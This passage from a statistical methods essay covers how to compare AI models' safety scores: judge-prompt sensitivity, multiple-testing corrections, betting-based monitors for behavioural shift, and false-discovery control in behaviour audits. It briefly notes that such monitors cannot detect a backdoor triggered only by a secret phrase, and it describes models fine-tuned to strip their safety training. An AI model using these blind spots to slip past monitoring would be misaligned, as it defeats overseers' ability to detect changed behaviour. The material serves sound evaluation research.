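The measured difference between two models can also depend on how the evaluator words the judge's instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses under each of 12 prompts, all of which defined harm in the same way. The prompts varied in whether they asked for a verdict on each claim in a response or one overall verdict, and in whether they described the judge as an expert. Each of the four combinations had three wordings.

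| Model | Lowest harmful rate | Highest harmful rate | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 24.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 17.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 2.1 |

Changing the wording of the prompt but not its type shifted DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. The shift differs so much between models that it does not cancel when they are compared. On the same responses, the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 ranges from 10 to 32 points, and some models with similar rates switch order.

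A model with many borderline responses is probably more sensitive to the judge's strictness. Sensitivity also depends on the type of harm. The rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 points across prompts, while the rate for harassment stayed at zero under all of them. Zhang had no human labels, so the results don't show which prompt is most accurate. Some of the variation may reflect different ideas of what counts as harmful more than errors.

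Comparing whole distributions gives some protection against these errors. If model B is worse than model A at every threshold, a stricter judge that raises both models' scores by the same rule cannot make A look worse than B. It only moves the gap along the scale. Zhang's judge gave yes-or-no verdicts, so the study does not show whether real changes in wording follow such a rule.

### The wording of the requests

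Rewording the requests changes the models' actual behaviour, but a difference found with one phrasing can still look like a general difference in safety. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question.

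No form was the most dangerous for every model. Of the 20 comparisons between a new form and the original, six were significant after Holm's correction, and most of those showed fewer unsafe responses. The effect on a comparison can still be large:

| Form of the request | GPT-4o-mini, unsafe responses | DeepSeek V3, unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6% | 18.9% |
| Chinese translation | 13.5% | 20.0% |
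| Indirect question | 8.4% | 6.8% |

DeepSeek looks much less safe than GPT-4o-mini with the original requests but slightly safer with the indirect questions. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests received a safe response in their original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Random variation does not explain this, because the safety verdict never changed when Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests five times each to two of the models at the most deterministic setting.

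Three of the four new forms relied on Chinese machine translation, so the five forms do not represent all the ways people might phrase a request. An evaluator can claim a difference across these forms, but would need a broader set to claim one for other phrasings.

### Checks to plan in advance

Human raters should score a random sample of responses from each model without knowing which model wrote each response, and the evaluator should compare the judge's error rates across models. Zhou and colleagues had a person label 185 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and found a kappa of 0.86 between the person and the judge. Kappa was at least 0.81 for English, Chinese and mixed text separately. To support a comparison between models, an evaluator would need the same breakdown by model.

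A small check of this kind can easily miss a bias that matters. Detecting the difference between wrong-flag rates of 2% and 5% with 80% power takes about 590 safe responses from each model. Responses that people labelled to help write or adjust the judge's prompt cannot also be used for the check, because the judge will look more accurate on them than it is.

**A second judge** should come from a different company than the main judge, preferably one whose models are not in the comparison. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore 250 responses and found a kappa of 0.67 with their main judge, Claude. Two of the tested models were also from OpenAI, so GPT-4o was better suited to this check than to the main scoring.

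The evaluator should rerun the whole envelope test with the second judge's scores. Requiring a significant result from both judges cannot increase the chance of a false alarm, but reporting whichever result is significant can. Two judges may prefer the same style, so their agreement doesn't prove a difference is real. Judges can also disagree because they apply different standards. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, unlike the other five judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the responses about regulated advice unsafe because it treated giving such advice as unsafe in itself.

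The evaluator can write several versions of the judge's instructions beforehand and average each response's scores across them. Each response still has one score, so the shuffle does not change. The evaluator should also report the gap between models under each version, because the average can hide a result that depends on a single version.

Every model should receive the same request texts. Zhou and colleagues prepared theirs in advance because, if each model had translated or rephrased the requests itself, its safety score would have partly reflected its skill at rewording. The shuffle treats the versions of a request as one group of related prompts.

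## Testing many evaluations and every new release

A global envelope limits false alarms only for the curves that the evaluator puts into it. Twenty separate 5% envelopes, one for each of 20 independent evaluations, give at least one false alarm 64% of the time when the models do not differ. Repeating a test over time has the same effect. With a fresh, independent check every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

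$$1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$$

### A fixed set of evaluations

Suppose a developer compares a new release with the current model on 20 independent evaluations. Five of the envelopes have (invented) p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.012, and the other 15 p-values are above 0.10. The developer could analyse them in any of these ways:

| Method at the 5% level | Result | What the developer can say |
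|---|---|---|
| One combined envelope | p-value of about 0.02 | The models differ somewhere in the 20 evaluations |
| Holm's correction across the envelopes | 2 evaluations | The models differ on both, with at most a 5% chance that the method names any evaluation wrongly |
| Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure | 5 evaluations | The models probably differ on most of these, since on average at most 5% of such findings are false |

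The combined envelope applies the two-step procedure to several types of curve, one per evaluation. It is most useful when the evaluations overlap, for example when a judge scores the same transcripts on several dozen dimensions. Each shuffle must then move all of a transcript's scores together.

A developer may instead want to claim that the release is no worse on any evaluation. Correcting for multiple tests can then increase the chance of releasing a worse model. In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a rule that releases a new model unless a test detects harm. On one group of test cases, the model's average score fell by 0.022, just over the tolerance of 0.020. With 512 examples per group, the rule released the model in 92.7% of trials when there was one group and in 99.7% when there were 32, because the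 correction for 32 tests made harm harder to detect.

The safer rule requires positive evidence, in every group, that the loss is within the tolerance. With 32 groups, it released the same model in only 2.6% of trials. The rule needs no correction for the number of groups, because a harmful model would have to pass the test on the group where it is harmful, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, the rule has less power to detect that a model is acceptable. When Zhang and colleagues tried a version of it on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 35 to 37 examples per digit, no updated network passed, although some were more accurate on average than the one they would have replaced.

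### A test that can run all year

If the developer knows that there will be 52 checks, a Bonferroni correction lowers the limit for each to 0.00096. If the number of checks is unknown, the developer can divide the 5% into smaller and smaller portions, such as $0.05/(t(t+1))$ for check number $t$. The total never exceeds 5%, but the limit falls from 0.025 at the first check to 0.00045 at the tenth and 0.00002 at the 52nd.

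Developers may also collect more responses after a non-significant result and test again. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value as data arrive is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

Tests based on betting avoid this problem. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed one for developers and regulators who want to know whether a model still behaves like an approved baseline version:

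1. Send the same prompt to the baseline model and the current model.
2. Score both responses for the behaviour of interest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Call the scores $b$ and $b'$.
3. Use a small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier pairs, to convert each score into a number between −0.5 and 0.5. The result of the bet is $S = 1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')$.
4. Multiply the running wealth, which starts at 1, by $S$.
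5. If the wealth has reached $1/\alpha$, which is 20 at the 5% level, stop and report a change. Otherwise, retrain the network with the new pair included and continue.

Suppose the current model usually scored higher in earlier pairs, so the trained network gives 0.2 to low scores and −0.2 to high ones. A pair with a low baseline score and a high current-model score multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and the reverse multiplies it by 0.6. A pair with two low or two high scores leaves it unchanged. If these values stay fixed, 30 pairs of the first kind and 10 of the second bring the wealth to $1.4^{30} \times 0.6^{10} \approx 146$, far above 20. With 20 of each, it would be about 0.03.

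If the two models have the same score distribution, the factors 1.4 and 0.6 are equally likely and average 1. The average is 1 for any bet that the tester fixes before seeing the pair, so the expected wealth stays at 1 whatever stopping rule the tester uses. If the tester stops when the wealth reaches 20, the expected wealth is at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, or 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality. This limit holds even if the tester checks the wealth after every pair, stops early or extends the test.

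The tester can also carry one running wealth across a series of releases. As long as every release behaves like the baseline, the chance of any false alarm in the entire series is at most 5%, whereas starting a new test for each release would add up to another 5% per release. The tester should keep drawing new prompts, because with a fixed list the wealth can grow from bets on differences specific to those prompts.

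To allow small shifts, Richter and colleagues divide each result by $e^{\epsilon}$:

$$S = \frac{1 + \phi(b) - \phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable distance between the two score distributions. The distance is the largest average value of $\phi(b) - \phi(b')$ that any permitted network could achieve. If the true distance is at most $\epsilon$, then $S$ averages at most $(1+\epsilon)/e^{\epsilon}$, which never exceeds 1. Dividing by $e^{\epsilon}$ for each pair reduces the wealth by a factor of about 45 over 1,000 pairs when $\epsilon = 0.0038$. The distance is also a poor measure of harm, because if the scores of 1% of responses change, it can be at most 0.01, however severe those responses become.

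### What the toxicity experiments found

Richter and colleagues tested the method on prompts that often lead to toxic text, and scored the responses with an automatic toxicity classifier. They fine-tuned three small chat models on harmful answers to remove their safety training, and saved ten versions of each during the process. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 model almost 80% of the time. Detecting larger changes took fewer prompts, often a few hundred.

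To measure false alarms, each original model was compared with itself on up to 4,000 prompts. The betting test gave one false alarm in 72 runs, while a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated after every 25 prompts gave four. A difference of three runs is weak evidence, so the betting test's mathematical guarantee is a better reason to prefer it.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code, and its average toxicity rose. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the estimated distance from changing only the model's sampling settings. The test then detected all five versions in every run. The most toxic version was fine-tuned to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It was more toxic than a comparison model that its developer had trained to refuse less.

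The test is not designed to find isolated changes, such as a backdoor that only a secret phrase triggers. An alarm also doesn't show which scores changed, but an evaluator could find out by collecting fresh responses after the alarm and drawing an envelope from them.

### Later work on updates and monitoring

A long run of unsuccessful bets makes a later change harder to detect. If the wealth has fallen to 0.03, it must grow more than 600-fold to reach 20. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) starts a new bet with every observation and adds up the wealth from all of them. This changes the guarantee. A false alarm will come eventually, but with an alarm threshold of 10,000, the monitor runs for at least 10,000 observations on average before one occurs. The guarantee is approximate because the method estimates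 normal behaviour from a sample, though a sample of 30 was enough in the paper's experiments.

All of these guarantees depend on their assumptions. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) replayed real forecasting data through monitors of this type, which raised an alarm in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends counting a monitor's alarms on data known to be clean before trusting it. For a safety monitor, that could mean comparing a model with itself, as Richter and colleagues did.

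*PACE* (2026) uses a betting test to decide whether to accept updates to agents that repeatedly edit themselves. When the agents kept every edit that scored higher, 33% to 53% of the accepted edits were false improvements. The betting test accepted none of these and still accepted the one real improvement.

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) uses four betting tests to decide whether an update improved accuracy, worsened it or changed it by less than a tolerance. The tests combine a judge's predictions with human labels, and people can stop labelling as soon as the evidence is conclusive. People also need to label some prompts on which the judge is confident, because it is occasionally wrong about them. If those prompts are rarely checked, a mistake would reduce a test's wealth so much that every bet has to stay small. A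 common rule that concentrates on uncertain prompts needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

A tolerance creates a further risk when developers compare each release only with the previous one. If the share of severe outputs rises by 1 percentage point in each of twelve releases, every increase is within a 2-point margin, but the last model is 12 points worse than the first. In simulations of self-improving systems, *TAME* (2026) found that comparing each update with its predecessor prevented large losses only when the tolerance was zero. Comparing each update with the starting version or the best version so far also worked with small tolerances. Developers should therefore keep a fixed reference model.

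### E-values

The wealth in a betting test is an example of an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null hypothesis. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, show that the average of several e-values for the same hypothesis is itself an e-value. So is their product, if each one is valid given the results before it. Ordinary p-values cannot be averaged or multiplied in this way, but they can be converted:

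$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa - 1}$$

where the tester chooses $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 in advance. With $\kappa = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.04 becomes an e-value of 2.5.

This conversion could turn weekly envelopes into a single running test. The idea follows from the rules above but does not appear to have been published. Four consecutive weeks with p-values of 0.04 would bring the wealth to $2.5^4 \approx 39$, enough to report a difference, although no single week is near the Bonferroni limit of 0.00096. A week with a p-value of 0.5 would multiply the wealth by 0.71. Both models would need fresh responses every week, because reusing the old model's responses would carry the same lucky or unlucky draw from one week to the next. The conversion works less well if the evidence comes all at once, since a single week would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach 20.

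### Behaviours proposed after looking at the outputs

In an exploratory audit, nobody knows beforehand which behaviours to test. A language model might read a second model's outputs and propose a pattern, for instance that the second model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Those outputs cannot then be used to test the pattern independently.

In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such findings are false. They ran five heuristic methods on two text tasks and three image tasks, then tried to replicate each finding with 100 new queries. The methods ranged in complexity from asking the model about its own behaviour to using an investigator agent that keeps a research log. The false discovery rates were mostly between 0.4 and 0.95, although one method achieved 0.08 on one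 task.

Their first remedy uses half of the queries to propose patterns and the other half to test them. It converts the p-values to e-values and applies e-BH, a procedure that Wang and Ramdas (2020) introduced in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. For $K$ patterns and a false discovery rate of at most $\alpha$, e-BH finds the largest $k$ for which

$$k\text{-th largest e-value} \ge \frac{K}{k\alpha}$$

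and reports the patterns with the $k$ largest e-values. With 20 patterns and a 10% limit, a single finding needs an e-value of 200, while five findings need at least 40 each.

e-BH is Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure applied to $1/E$, as *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) explains. It works under any dependence between the tests, whereas Benjamini and Hochberg's usual guarantee requires a form of positive dependence, as *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) notes. This helps here because patterns in one model's behaviour can overlap in unpredictable ways. However, e-BH has lower power. With $\kappa = 0.5$, an e-value of 40 requires a p-value of 0.00016, but five p-values of 0.025 would be enough for the ordinary procedure. Choosing $\kappa = 0.1$ raises the required p-value only to 0.0013.

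In the experiments, e-BH brought the false discovery rates close to the 10% limit, though one method's rate was still 29% on an image task. With e-BH, the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

Part of the loss occurs because e-BH needs a maximum number of patterns set in advance, and a high maximum makes every finding harder to report. Madras and colleagues developed DISCO, which uses the number of patterns it actually tests. In each round, an agent proposes a new pattern or returns to an old one, and new queries update that pattern's e-value. DISCO stops testing a pattern when its e-value reaches 50 or after three rounds. In the standard version, the agent is shown only the broad range of each e-value, not the outputs, which limits how far lucky results can influence the number of patterns tested. DISCO then applies e-BH with an adjusted limit.

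The table shows the average number of true discoveries per run, with the false discovery rate in brackets:

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best heuristic method | 4.0 (0.27) | 3.7 (0.51) |
| The same method with e-BH | 3.0 (0.02) | 2.7 (0.10) |
| Round-by-round testing with a fixed maximum | 4.4 (0.01) | 4.1 (0.00) |
| DISCO | 7.1 (0.00) | 6.9 (0.01) |
| Round-by-round testing without correction for many patterns | 7.9 (0.01) | 5.9 (0.01) |

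DISCO more than makes up for the loss, but the gain varies by task. On the mirror-image task, which was the hardest, it made about one true discovery per run, no more than the simpler methods. The uncorrected version also did well, probably because most of the patterns it reported were real. But in a synthetic test where real patterns were rare, its false discovery rate exceeded the limit. None of the tasks involved dangerous behaviour, so the results don't show how many real safety problems DISCO would find.

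Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that passing an adaptive audit certifies a model only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failure whenever one exists.

### A plan to fix before testing

An evaluator can prevent most of these problems by writing down the following before seeing any results:

1. The models, the pairs to compare and, for a series of releases, the fixed reference model.
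2. The evaluations, including the prompts, the judge's instructions and the unit to shuffle.
3. The test curve, the thresholds, the number of shuffles and the smallest difference that matters.
4. The error budget, and how much of it each release and each monitor may spend.
5. The decision that follows from each possible result, including a non-significant one.
6. The prompts reserved for confirmation.

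For example, a developer with four releases a year and 20 evaluations could allow a 1% chance of a false alarm for each release, with Holm's correction across the evaluations. It could allow another 1% for a betting monitor, which would raise an alarm when its wealth reached 100. The total for the year is 5%. Holm's smallest limit is then 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 shuffles and preferably many more. With 200 responses per model, if one model gives no severe outputs, the other must give at least twelve for the test to find a difference. If the test is too insensitive, the developer should collect more responses or drop the less important evaluations before testing starts.

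Surprising results may call for a stricter significance level. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments on how AI affects people's performance, uses 0.005 for novel causal claims.

New data matter most when a developer modifies a release that failed. Zhang and colleagues treat the modified version as a new attempt that needs new data, unless the plan allowed for repeated testing. They simulated a developer who tries 100 slightly harmful candidates on the same data and releases any that passes a 5% test. This developer released a harmful model in 97.5% of trials, compared with 3.0% after a correction for the 100 candidates. It is safer to choose one candidate using development prompts and test it once on reserved prompts. An evaluator with five leads from an exploratory audit can likewise test each one on new responses at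 the 1% level.

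## False alarm rates compared with other corrections

A global envelope test gives far fewer false alarms than a set of uncorrected tests. It has no built-in advantage over other valid corrections on false alarms, because all such methods are designed to keep the false alarm rate within the same limit, usually 5%. They can differ in power and in how much they show about where the models differ.

### Compared with no correction

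Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions, with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' underlying scores. Over 2,000 repetitions, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level was:

| Method | At least one false alarm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Six uncorrected pairwise tests | 19.2% | 0.9 points |
| The same tests with a Bonferroni correction | 4.2% | 0.5 points |
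| Analysis of variance that accounts for the question | 5.2% | 0.5 points |

Both corrected figures are close to 5%. A valid envelope over the six pairs would also keep the false alarm rate within 5%, so in 100 evaluations like this one, either the envelope or Bonferroni would prevent about 14 false alarms.

On real data, nobody knows which of the differences removed by a correction were false alarms. Mandujano Reyes compared six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. Their accuracies ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, and three did with Bonferroni or Holm. If all six models were equally accurate, 15 tests would give 0.75 false alarms on average, so some of the five differences are probably real, and the correction may have removed a real one. The benchmark's developers have released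 these models' answers to all 12,032 questions, so researchers could check the two removed differences on the 10,535 unused questions.

Whether all three differences stay significant after the Bonferroni correction depends on the analysis. When Mandujano Reyes fitted a model with random effects for subjects and questions, the difference between Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Yi-6B had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033.

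A correction can also change how people read a ranking. In the nine-model knowledge test that *evalci* reanalyses, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after Holm's correction for all 36 pairs. Without the correction, all three would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 (a normal approximation from the published accuracies). Only the models' overall accuracies are public, so the analysis could not pair their answers by question. With paired answers, some of the three gaps might have been significant even after correction.

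### How the main rivals work

**Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with Holm's correction** compare each pair of models by the widest gap between the distribution functions of their scores. Each pair gets one p-value, which Holm's correction adjusts for the number of pairs. The test is weak at detecting differences in the tails because its band has the same width everywhere.

**Max-t intervals** divide each gap by its own standard error. The evaluator then estimates how the standardised gaps are correlated and finds the value $q$ that the largest of them would exceed only 5% of the time if all the true gaps were zero. Every comparison gets the interval

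$$\text{gap} \pm q \times \text{standard error}$$

and, in large samples, all the intervals contain their true gaps together 95% of the time. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, used this method to compare 15 open models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They tested 105 pairs in two prompt settings, which makes 210 gaps, and found $q = 3.51$. A Bonferroni correction would have needed about 3.68. The intervals were therefore about 4% narrower, which is worth roughly 9% more questions.

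Max-t intervals estimate the size of each gap, so an evaluator can compare them directly with a margin, whereas an envelope shows only which gaps would be unusual if the models did not differ. They also studentize each gap, which largely avoids the false alarms that pooled shuffling caused in the 20-model example. Like other studentized methods, max-t intervals work poorly when severe outputs are rare.

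**Romano–Wolf** is a step-down version of max-t that takes its limits from resampled data. It gives a corrected p-value for each comparison but no band to plot.

**Simultaneous bands from joint ranks** are the closest rival to an envelope of distribution functions. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, developed them mainly to check whether several runs of a simulation algorithm are drawing from the same distribution. For $L$ samples of $N$ values each, the method works as follows:

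1. Rank all $NL$ values together.
2. At each position in the ranking, count how many of the values up to that point come from each sample. If the samples have the same distribution, this count follows a hypergeometric distribution, like the number of red cards in a hand dealt from a shuffled pack.
3. Simulate many sets of samples that do not differ. For each set $m$, find the most surprising count anywhere:

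$$\gamma_m = 2\min_{l,\,i}\ \min\bigl\{P(X \le x_{li}),\ P(X \ge x_{li})\bigr\}$$

4. Take the value $\gamma$ that only 5% of the $\gamma_m$ fall below. At every position, draw the band so that it cuts off a probability of $\gamma/2$ at each end.

Here $x_{li}$ is the count for sample $l$ at position $i$. This is almost the same idea as the extreme rank, since both order curves by their smallest p-value, but Säilynoja and colleagues calculate the p-values from a formula instead of ranking the shuffled curves. Their band depends only on the number and size of the samples, so an evaluator could calculate it once and reuse it.

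The method does not work directly on judge scores, because it assumes that no two values tie. Säilynoja and colleagues leave tied data to future work. Although they do not propose it, the permutation argument also allows the evaluator to calculate the hypergeometric probabilities only at the nine thresholds and find $\gamma$ by shuffling the real scores. The number of one model's responses at or below a threshold is still hypergeometric when scores tie, and the shuffles contain the same ties as the data. This adaptation would in effect be a global envelope test with a different measure of extremeness.

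The table compares the methods for several models scored from 1 to 10:

| Method | Main assumption | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov with Holm | Exchangeable labels within each pair, if the evaluator shuffles | Which pairs differ |
| Max-t intervals | Enough data for a normal approximation | The size of every gap, with an interval |
| Romano–Wolf | Resamples that reproduce the real variation | A corrected p-value for every comparison |
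| Joint-rank bands | Independent values without ties | Which curves leave a common band |
| One global envelope | All models exchangeable | Which curves leave a common band |
| Pairwise envelopes with Holm | Exchangeable labels within each pair | Which pairs differ, with a band for each |

### Error rates and power in small samples

Arawjo compared eleven ways of handling multiple comparisons in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The simulations covered 3 to 20 models and 15 to 1,000 shared test items, with 500 repetitions of each setting. The false-alarm rates come from simulations in which all the models were equal. Power is the share of simulations in which the best model differed significantly from every other model. The table shows seven of the methods, for ratings from 1 to 5 and for yes-or-no scores:

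| Method | False alarms, ratings | Power, ratings | False alarms, yes/no | Power, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2.9% | 38.2% | 2.3% | 21.0% |
| Holm | 2.9% | 39.4% | 2.3% | 21.9% |
| Shaffer | 2.9% | 40.5% | 2.3% | 22.8% |
| Max-t | 4.3% | 39.5% | 3.5% | 21.9% |
| Romano–Wolf | 4.3% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 22.8% |
| Westfall–Young | 4.8% | 40.6% | 4.6% | 22.9% |
| Friedman–Nemenyi | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% | 7.8% |

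Friedman–Nemenyi, an older method based on each model's average rank, has the fewest false alarms but by far the lowest power. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of false alarms gains nothing from a method with only a tenth of that risk if it misses more real differences.

When all the models are equal, Bonferroni, Holm and Shaffer have identical false-alarm rates because they apply the same limit to the smallest p-value. The first rejection is then a false alarm, so later steps cannot change the rate. Max-t and Romano–Wolf match each other for the same reason. These rates therefore do not show how the methods behave when only some of the models differ.

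Shaffer's procedure improves on Holm's by using logic, without resampling. If models A and B differ, a third model cannot be equal to both. With five models, Holm's limit after one rejection is 0.05/9, but once two of the five differ, at most six of the ten pairs can still be truly equal, so Shaffer's limit is 0.05/6. This change gave as much power as Romano–Wolf.

The Westfall–Young correction is the best indication of how a global envelope test might perform, because an envelope test that orders curves by extreme rank is nearly the same procedure. Westfall–Young's power was about 2 percentage points higher than Bonferroni's and no higher than Shaffer's. Its advantage over Bonferroni may grow with the number of models, because Bonferroni's false-alarm rate for ratings fell from 3.9% with three models to 2.0% with 20, while Westfall–Young's stayed at 4.8%.

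These simulations compared only one average score per model. Tests at different thresholds on the same scale overlap more than tests of different pairs of models do, so an envelope could gain more when it tests whole distributions. The earlier ten-response example shows a large gain over Bonferroni, but no simulation has measured the average gain on judge scores.

The resampling methods were less reliable when outcomes were rare. On yes-or-no data with 50 items, Westfall–Young's false-alarm rate was 6.9%. An exact permutation test cannot exceed 5% when the labels are exchangeable, so this implementation may rely on an approximation. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items, but Shaffer's procedure for all comparisons if any model has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. This exception often applies in safety testing, for example when a model gives four severe outputs in 200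 responses.

Intervals had the same problem. Arawjo tested a bootstrap version of max-t, which draws new samples from the observed data. When some models really differed on yes-or-no scores, the intervals all contained their true gaps at once only 86% of the time on average, and 3% in the worst setting, instead of the intended 95%. If neither of two models gave a severe output, no new sample contains one either, so the interval has no width and wrongly rules out any difference. For intervals with a Šidák correction, the worst case was about 90%.

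### A rare severe output

The choice of method matters most in the severe tail. Suppose five models give 200 responses each, four of them never produce a severe output, and the fifth does so 5% of the time. The table shows how many severe outputs the fifth model must produce before each method reports a difference. (These are illustrative calculations from the formulas in this and earlier sections, not simulations.)

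| Method | Severe outputs needed | Power | What a rejection supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov with Holm | 35 | Practically zero | Two named models differ |
| Bonferroni over 90 comparisons | 12 | 30% | Two named models differ at a named score |
| Pairwise envelopes with Holm | 9 to 12 | 30% to 67% | Two named models differ |
| One severe threshold, chosen in advance, with Holm | 9 | 67% | Two named models differ at that score |
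| One envelope over all five models | About 5 | About 97% | The five models are not all alike |

The single envelope needs so few severe outputs because it compares the fifth model with 800 clean responses instead of 200. If all five models were alike, the chance of five severe outputs all coming from one particular model would be only about 0.0003. A suitable version of the joint-rank bands would have the same advantage. In simulations by Säilynoja and colleagues with one altered sample, the power of their bands did not depend on whether there were two, four or eight samples in total.

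The band supports a weaker claim than pairwise tests do. Säilynoja and colleagues interpret an exit from their band as evidence that at least one sample deviates from the others. When they raised the mean of one of four samples, the curves of the three unaltered samples also bent, in the opposite direction. An evaluator who wants to name the worse of two models has to use the pairwise rows of the table.

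If the evaluator can choose the single severe threshold in advance, it is at least as powerful as the envelopes here for pairwise claims, and much simpler. Both are clearly better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, as Konstantinou and colleagues' simulations of continuous data suggest they would be.

### When the prompt matters more than the correction

Li and Ni show that a method can keep false alarms near 5% and still select the wrong winner. They tested models of up to 7 billion parameters on four capability benchmarks. Each model answered every question under 16 prompt configurations, which combined four wordings of the instructions with four orders of the answer options. They ran all 16 configurations once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with two.

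Li and Ni measured false alarms by shuffling the model labels within each question and recomputing the max-t intervals. At least one pair differed significantly in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffled data sets, depending on the benchmark. Across all four benchmarks, this happened in 49 of 800 data sets (6.1%), about 1.5 standard errors above 5%. In a separate simulation of 2,000 benchmarks, the false alarm rate was 4.3%. The normal approximation therefore worked well with 2,365 questions per benchmark.

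On the real data, 16 of the 270 pairs changed order with the prompt setting. On ARC-Easy, Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points without solved examples and led by 16.6 points with two. Both gaps were significant after correction. When Li and Ni averaged the two settings, the analysis gave a single winner for 15 of the 16 pairs.

Fifteen of the 16 reversals involved Llama-3.2-3B, so they are better evidence about that model than about models in general. Formatting was part of the cause. Presenting the two examples as earlier chat turns, instead of placing them before the question, raised the model's accuracy on ARC-Easy from 67% to 89% when the answer options were in their original order. An evaluator who had used only the original format would have had a highly significant result that depended mostly on the prompt's layout.

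Li and Ni avoid this mistake by naming a winner only if the intervals for both settings exclude zero in the same direction. In simulations where the true ranking reversed between settings, this rule never produced a single winner, whereas the averaged analysis did for 64.6% of the reversed pairs. Yet the two methods had similar false-alarm rates when all the models were equal, at 5.1% and 4.3%. But the rule has less power. When the ranking was the same in both settings, it gave the correct verdict for 89.5% of pairs, while the averaged analysis found a difference for nearly all pairs.

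Another test compared each model with itself, using its scores on half of the 16 configurations against its scores on the other half. The rule named a false winner in 3.6% of 9,600 comparisons, and the averaged analysis did so in 18.7%. These are not ordinary false-alarm rates, because the two halves used different prompts and a model's accuracy can differ between them. The 3.6% is also low partly because the rule requires both settings to agree, which should make false winners very rare if sampling noise is the only cause.

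An envelope would have the same problem, so every model should answer the same prompt configurations. An evaluator with two prompt settings could put both sets of curves in one envelope, which keeps the overall false alarm limit at 5%, and call one model worse only if it does worse under both. The result would still apply only to the prompts tested. When Li and Ni named winners using two of the four wordings, the order reversed on the other two in 1.6% to 5.0% of checks.

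### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have used a global envelope test on AI safety scores. An equivalent analysis might exist under another name, since Westfall–Young and some forms of max-t are very similar to envelope tests. None of Arawjo's eleven strategies is a global envelope, and *evalci* offers only Holm's correction and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The case for envelopes in this field therefore rests on a mathematical guarantee and on simulations with other kinds of data.

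The most useful experiment would begin with a control in which the models are known not to differ. The evaluator would collect several runs of one model, label them as if they came from different models, and count how often the envelope test falsely reports a difference. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar baseline in *Open CDLM*, where they compare sets of real texts with one another to measure normal variation before judging generated text.

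If the evaluator assigns labels by randomly dividing one stored pool of responses, the labels are exchangeable by construction, so an exact permutation test is bound to pass. This still checks the software, and it can be repeated thousands of times without new responses. Random division was a more demanding test for Li and Ni, because max-t relies on an approximation that could have failed. Testing an envelope as evaluators would use it requires a separate run for each label, with its own session, date and calls to the judge model. A change in the company's serving software or in the judge could then cause a false difference, as it could in a real evaluation.

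A suitable design would be:

1. Choose one model, 200 prompts and a judge, and fix the thresholds, the shuffle and the 5% level.
2. Run the full evaluation five times and label the runs as models A to E.
3. Apply the envelope and every rival method to the same scores, and record whether each reports any difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh runs, 400 times in all.

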